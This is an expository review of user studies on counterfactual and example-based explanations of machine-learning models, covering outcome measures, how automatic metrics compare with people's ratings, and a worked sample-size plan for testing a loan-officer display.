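A counterfactual can be valid, close and realistic without helping its reader understand the model. Only tests with people can show whether it helps, and the results depend heavily on the task participants are given. A loan officer may like an explanation, learn to predict the model's output from it, make better lending decisions with it, or use it to catch the model's mistakes, and an explanation that succeeds at one of these can fail at the others.

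### Four outcomes and their control groups

| Outcome | What participants do | Whom to compare them with |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Rate an explanation, or choose between several | People who get an equally polished explanation with no real content |
| Predicting the model | Say what the model will output for new cases | People who saw the same cases and outputs without explanations |
| Better decisions | Make the real decision with the model's help | People who see only the model's output, and people who work without the model |
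| Noticing errors | Make the same decisions, scored only where the model is wrong | People who see only the model's output |

Whether people like an explanation is the easiest thing to measure. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 people recruited through personal contacts chose between causal and counterfactual explanations of events in a smart environment. A designer can learn from a study like this which wording people prefer, but not whether they learned anything from either explanation.

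*Rules or Weights?* (2026) defines two kinds of prediction test. In forward simulation, a person estimates the model's output for an instance. In counterfactual simulation, she changes a feature so that the output will be different. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a sensible procedure for forward simulation, in which participants see the model's answer after each guess during training but not during the test. Neighbouring examples labelled with the model's outputs partly give away the answer if they stay on the screen, so a test of learning should remove them.

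Tests of how well people make decisions need a group that sees the model's prediction without an explanation, because the prediction may help on its own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation by showing them to the same person in stages.

A placebo explanation, which carries no information about the model, is also worth including. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with a model's help. Some participants saw the two nearest neighbours, some a LIME heatmap, and some a heatmap that highlighted words at random. All three groups made better decisions than people without explanations. The random highlighting probably helped by making people follow the model, which was better at the task than they were.

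Over-reliance means accepting a model's wrong outputs, and people's average accuracy over all cases can hide it. Researchers should therefore report people's accuracy separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. Both figures matter because someone who rejects every recommendation will catch every error but also reject every correct recommendation.

### Do automatic scores match people's ratings?

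Developers usually compare counterfactual methods by computed scores such as sparsity and proximity. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven such scores match what people think of the explanations.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features changed |
| Proximity | Total size of the changes |
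| Closeness | Average distance from the counterfactual to its five nearest training records |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to each other |
| Oracle score | Probability of the new class according to the model, multiplied by the probability according to a second model |
| Trust score | Distance to the nearest other class, divided by distance to the new class |
| Completeness | How much of the importance of the model's top five features belongs to features that changed |

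The researchers trained classifiers on three datasets, on poisonous mushrooms, seven levels of obesity, and heart disease. They generated counterfactuals with a prototype-guided search and picked 85 that covered the range of scores (30 for mushrooms, 30 for obesity and 25 for heart disease). Each of 167 online participants rated 12 of them, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants rated whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Answers to the five questions tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers also averaged them into one quality score.

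Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with that quality score, at 0.31. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in absolute value. The results also varied by dataset. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity had negative correlations with several ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness had positive ones, from 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

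Combining the metrics didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model. On average, even the best kind, random forests, predicted held-out ratings worse than guessing the mean rating. In the example they show in detail, the best combination explained 33% of the variation in satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals. Some of that is probably luck, because it was the best of 127 combinations tested on 25 counterfactuals.

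The study could reliably detect only strong relationships. Within one dataset, it had an 80% chance of finding a correlation of 0.5 or more. If the true correlation were 0.3, a sample of 30 would give a significant result only about 36% of the time. The heart disease result is therefore compatible with a moderate correlation. To detect metrics that jointly explain 15% of the variation, the study would have needed about 89 counterfactuals per dataset.

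There are two other reasons for caution. Average ratings differed little between counterfactuals, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on a four-point scale, and raters agreed little with one another, so the metrics had little stable variation to predict. The direction of the correlations is also uncertain. The scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing it. They conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes to the mushrooms, but if they didn't reverse the scale, the negative correlations mean the opposite.

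The overall match is weak whichever way the scale runs. A developer shouldn't assume that people will find a sparser counterfactual better. Proximity and sparsity still measure how much a person would have to change, which matters for recourse whether or not people like the counterfactual. The ratings measure only how much people like a counterfactual, so the study doesn't show whether any of the metrics predict what people learn.

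### Counterfactuals compared with no explanation

A game gave some of the clearest early evidence that people can learn from counterfactuals. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) had participants choose plants to feed a group of aliens, whose numbers grew or shrank depending on the meal. After every second choice, everyone saw a summary of their recent choices, and half also saw a counterfactual, a different meal that would have led to a better result. The setting was imaginary so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

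In the first experiment, with 39 people, growth in the number of aliens depended on three plants. The group given counterfactuals improved steadily and was better at identifying the relevant plants. In the other group, nobody had more than the minimum of two aliens by the last round. In the second experiment, with 43 people and only two relevant plants, counterfactuals again led to faster growth, but both groups identified the relevant plants about equally well. When people can work out a rule for themselves, an explanation may help them improve faster without helping them state the rule any better.

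The comparison somewhat favours the counterfactuals, because each one also suggests a better meal, which a participant could copy without understanding why it worked. A control group that received equally good meals unrelated to its own choices would have shown how much the contrast itself helped. In a follow-up with the same game, Kuhl and colleagues found that people learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from ones restricted to plausible values.

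Results on realistic tasks are less consistent. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (Dorsch and Moll, 2024) describes a 2022 income-prediction experiment by Le and colleagues. The experiment used counterfactuals to explain the model's confidence, such as by showing how much lower the confidence would be if a married person were divorced. Participants who saw the counterfactuals were more accurate than those given no explanation, and they switched to the model's answer more often.

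The most direct recent test found no clear benefit from ordinary counterfactuals. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) studied 236 people who estimated Dutch house prices with help from a random forest. Each person received one of four treatments: no explanation, feature importance scores, an ordinary counterfactual, which gives one value for each feature, or an interval counterfactual, which gives a range. The counterfactuals showed what would lower the model's predicted price by €50,000.

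The experiment had three parts:

1. For 20 houses, participants saw the features, the model's price and any explanation, then estimated the true price.
2. For another 20, they saw only the features, and estimated both the true price and the model's price.
3. For 30 more, they chose whether to use the model's estimate or their own. Smaller errors gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift card.

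The table shows how each explanation affected the error in the first part, compared with no explanation. The units are roughly standard deviations, and negative numbers mean smaller errors.

| Explanation | Effect on error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Single counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

Only the comparison with no explanation was significant, so the results don't show that intervals are better than the other explanations, although Röber and colleagues say they clearly do. The interval and single counterfactuals differ by only 0.04, and the p-values imply a standard error of about 0.07.

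In the second part, no group was significantly better at predicting the model's price. In the third, people who had seen intervals chose the model significantly more often than the control group did. The coefficient was 3.99 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds of choosing the model by about 54 for any one person. Odds ratios this large can arise when many people make the same choice nearly every time, and they don't mean that people relied on the model 54 times as often. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

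The extra reliance probably helped here, since participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment. But the study didn't test whether they knew when to stop trusting the model. Interval counterfactuals improved participants' estimates when they could see the model's price and encouraged them to use that price, but didn't measurably improve their ability to predict it.

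### Examples compared with rules, weights and heatmaps

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, each with 45 people. Healthy volunteers imagined having type 1 diabetes and chose insulin doses with advice from a system. One group read rules, such as the temperature above which the advice would change. Another saw two past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which the alternative had. A third group got no explanation.

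In the first experiment, rules helped people identify which factor had decided the advice, while examples helped no more than giving no explanation. Neither significantly improved people's predictions of the advice. How well people thought they understood the system was unrelated to how well they predicted its advice, with a correlation of −0.007. In the second experiment, the advice was wrong a third of the time. People followed it more often with either kind of explanation than with none, but neither kind significantly improved their decisions. With about 15 people per group, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

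Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed how much the choice of task can matter. Participants saw photographs of meals and had help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI explained its decisions with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide about the fat content. They did equally well with both kinds of explanation (64% correct), and 62% preferred the examples.

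In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. This time, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and people also trusted them more. But when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with examples and 48% with ingredient lists. A team that had asked only about preference in this task would have chosen the explanation with which people caught fewer of the AI's errors. Overall accuracy was 46% for people working alone, 68% with the AI's help and 74% when the AI also gave explanations, but people with explanations still did no better than the AI alone.

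In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared nearest neighbours with heatmaps that mark the important pixels in an image. They asked 320 lay people whether a classifier's label for a photograph was correct. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap or the three nearest training images from the predicted class. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday objects and animals, and from a separate set of dog breeds.

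On ImageNet, people's accuracy was 76.1% with neighbours, 72.6% with GradCAM, a common heatmap method, and 72.4% with confidence alone. On dogs, it was 57.2%, 60.6% and 61.7% respectively. A heatmap that marked the most prominent object without using the classifier did about as well as GradCAM on both datasets. Automatic scores for heatmaps correlated with people's accuracy at 0.22 at best, so the problem that Liedeker and colleagues found isn't limited to counterfactuals.

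Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, watched 26 people think aloud while they used a model to guess either someone's income or, from a short biography, someone's profession. Participants first judged 16 cases without the model. They then judged the same cases with it, using LIME weights for eight and two nearest neighbours per case for the other eight. Each neighbour was shown with the model's prediction and the true answer.

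| Task | Without the model | With LIME weights | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose many cases that the model got wrong, so its accuracy on them was 62.5%. People shown neighbours did better than that, which is rare in such studies. But on ordinary cases, the models for the two tasks were right 80.8% and 75.4% of the time. If participants accepted right predictions and rejected wrong ones at the same rates on those cases as in the study, their accuracy with neighbours would be about 80.7% and 75.8%, almost the same as the models'. With LIME weights, it would be about 73% on both tasks, worse than the models alone.

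When the model was wrong about a case and about both its neighbours, participants gave the right answer in 20 of 23 cases. When it was wrong about the case but right about both neighbours, they did so in only 9 of 33. The neighbours therefore helped mainly by showing participants that the model was unreliable for similar cases. Without that warning, participants usually accepted the model's error.

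### Why the results conflict

| Study | Examples shown | Compared with | When the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Waa and colleagues | Two past situations, neither showing a mistake by the system | No explanation | No separate figure, but people followed advice more | No significant difference |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Four similar meals | Ingredient lists | 63% against 48% | No significant difference |
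| Nguyen and colleagues, ImageNet | Three images of the predicted class | Confidence only | Better on adversarial images | 76% against 72% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, dogs | Three images of the predicted class | Confidence only | Worse on adversarial images | 57% against 62% |
| Chen and colleagues, income | Two neighbours with predictions and true answers | LIME weights | 38% against 18% | 71% against 61% |
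| Chen and colleagues, profession | Two neighbours with predictions and true answers | LIME weights | 49% against 23% | 71% against 64% |

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies' examples differed in what they revealed about the model's mistakes. The diabetes volunteers never saw an example in which the system had failed, so the examples could only reassure them. Chen and colleagues showed failures beside successes, and people used them. The researchers also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples were worse than feature weights at helping people decide when to rely on a model, but note that it used a different kind of example.

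How much examples help also depends on what people know about the subject. Most people can see that a bird doesn't look like the three birds beside it, but few can tell two similar dog breeds apart. The neighbours of a misclassified dog often look almost identical to it, so they seem to confirm the wrong label. Ford and Keane's test with Kannada letters suggests that showing typical examples instead of the nearest ones could help.

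Expertise in machine learning seems to matter less. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers, those shown neighbours scored 77% and those shown GradCAM scored 68%. Lay people also scored higher with neighbours. Most of the participants in Chen and colleagues' study had experience with machine learning, and their background had no significant effect. Both samples are too small to rule out a difference.

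The proportion of errors in the test can reverse a result, because it affects whether people score better by doubting the model or by agreeing with it. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the classifier was wrong about two thirds of the images, half of them adversarial. When they left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, neighbours gave the best result for dogs as well, at 82.9% compared with 81.1% for the classifier alone.

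These experiments also showed people different numbers of examples, from two to four, but none varied only that number. Borowski and colleagues did, and found that people were more accurate with more images. But those people were learning a visual pattern, so the result may not apply to loan officers, who would have to compare every feature of every extra record.

Asking participants to think aloud can change a study's results. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud during the real task, 8 preferred the examples, as people had in the prediction task. Speaking probably made them examine the explanations more closely. Chen and colleagues' participants also thought aloud whenever they used the model, so they may have done better than a loan officer would when working quickly and in silence.

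### A test plan for a bank

Suppose a bank wants to show loan officers two similar past loans beside its model's recommendation, to help them notice when the model is wrong.

**Task.** Each officer judges whether the borrowers repaid 40 past loans. The bank knows the outcomes, and the model didn't train on these loans. The model's recommendation is wrong for 12 of them. The program draws each officer's cases from a large pool, so the result doesn't depend on 12 particular borrowers.

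**Conditions.** The program assigns officers at random to one of three groups:

- The recommendation alone.
- The recommendation with the two most similar past loans, including the model's prediction and the actual outcome for each.
- The recommendation with two past loans chosen at random, in the same layout.

The random loans are the placebo. If they work as well as the similar ones, similarity isn't what helps.

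The steps in the test should follow the same order as in the bank's normal practice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared a one-step procedure, in which people see the AI's suggestion immediately, with a two-step one, in which they first choose for themselves. The two-step version shows when the model changes someone's mind, but committing first may make people less likely to defer to the model.

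**Measures.** The main measure is the share of correct decisions on the 12 loans where the model is wrong. The team also records accuracy on the other 28. Before the main task, officers judge ten loans without the model to establish their baseline accuracy. Afterwards, they predict the model's output for ten new applications with no examples on the screen, then rate how useful they found the display.

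**Sample size.** The team decides that the examples are worth their cost only if they raise the main measure by at least 10 percentage points. The number of officers needed per group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest gain worth having, 0.10, and σ² is the variance of officers' scores. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting the gain. With 12 cases and accuracy near 50%, chance contributes 0.5 × 0.5 / 12 = 0.0208 to the variance. Real differences between officers add 0.0225 if their standard deviation is 0.15, for a total of 0.0433. The test therefore needs 2 × 10.5 × 0.0433 / 0.01, or about 91 officers per group.

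The examples have to beat both the recommendation alone and the placebo. With a 90% chance of success in each comparison, the chance of succeeding in both is at least 80%. The bank should recruit 102 officers per group, or 306 in all, which allows for one in ten dropping out.

The figure of 0.15 is a guess that a pilot study should replace. Nguyen and colleagues' scores for people who classified dogs with only the model's confidence to help them imply real differences of about 0.07 between people in overall accuracy. People may differ more in how readily they question a recommendation. Doubling the number of loans to 80 would reduce the number of officers needed to about 70 per group, but it would also tire them.

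Few banks can spare 306 loan officers. With 20 per group, the test could reliably detect only gains of about 21 points or more. A company with a popular product can test on its users instead, as Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) did with 1,150 people on the drawing site QuickDraw in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*. Researchers are also trying language models as substitute participants. One prompt in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) has a model play a study participant who sees an AI's prediction and two nearest neighbours. The bank could use such a model to find confusing instructions before the pilot, but it shouldn't count the model's answers as results unless the model over-relies on the same cases as its officers do.

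Before collecting any data, the team writes down what results would count against the examples. With 91 officers per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points either side of the measured gain. If the gain over the recommendation alone is less than 4 points, the interval excludes a gain of 10 points, and the examples have failed. A gain between 4 and 6 points is inconclusive. If officers accept significantly more wrong recommendations with the examples than without them, the bank should drop the display, even if the officers rate it highly.

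The examples could also help officers catch the model's errors and still make lending decisions worse overall. If the model is right on 85% of ordinary applications, a 10-point gain in officers' accuracy on the ones it gets wrong adds 1.5 points to their overall accuracy. A 1.8-point loss on those it gets right would cancel that gain. The test is too small to measure such a loss precisely, so the bank should keep comparing officers' decisions with loan outcomes after it introduces the display.
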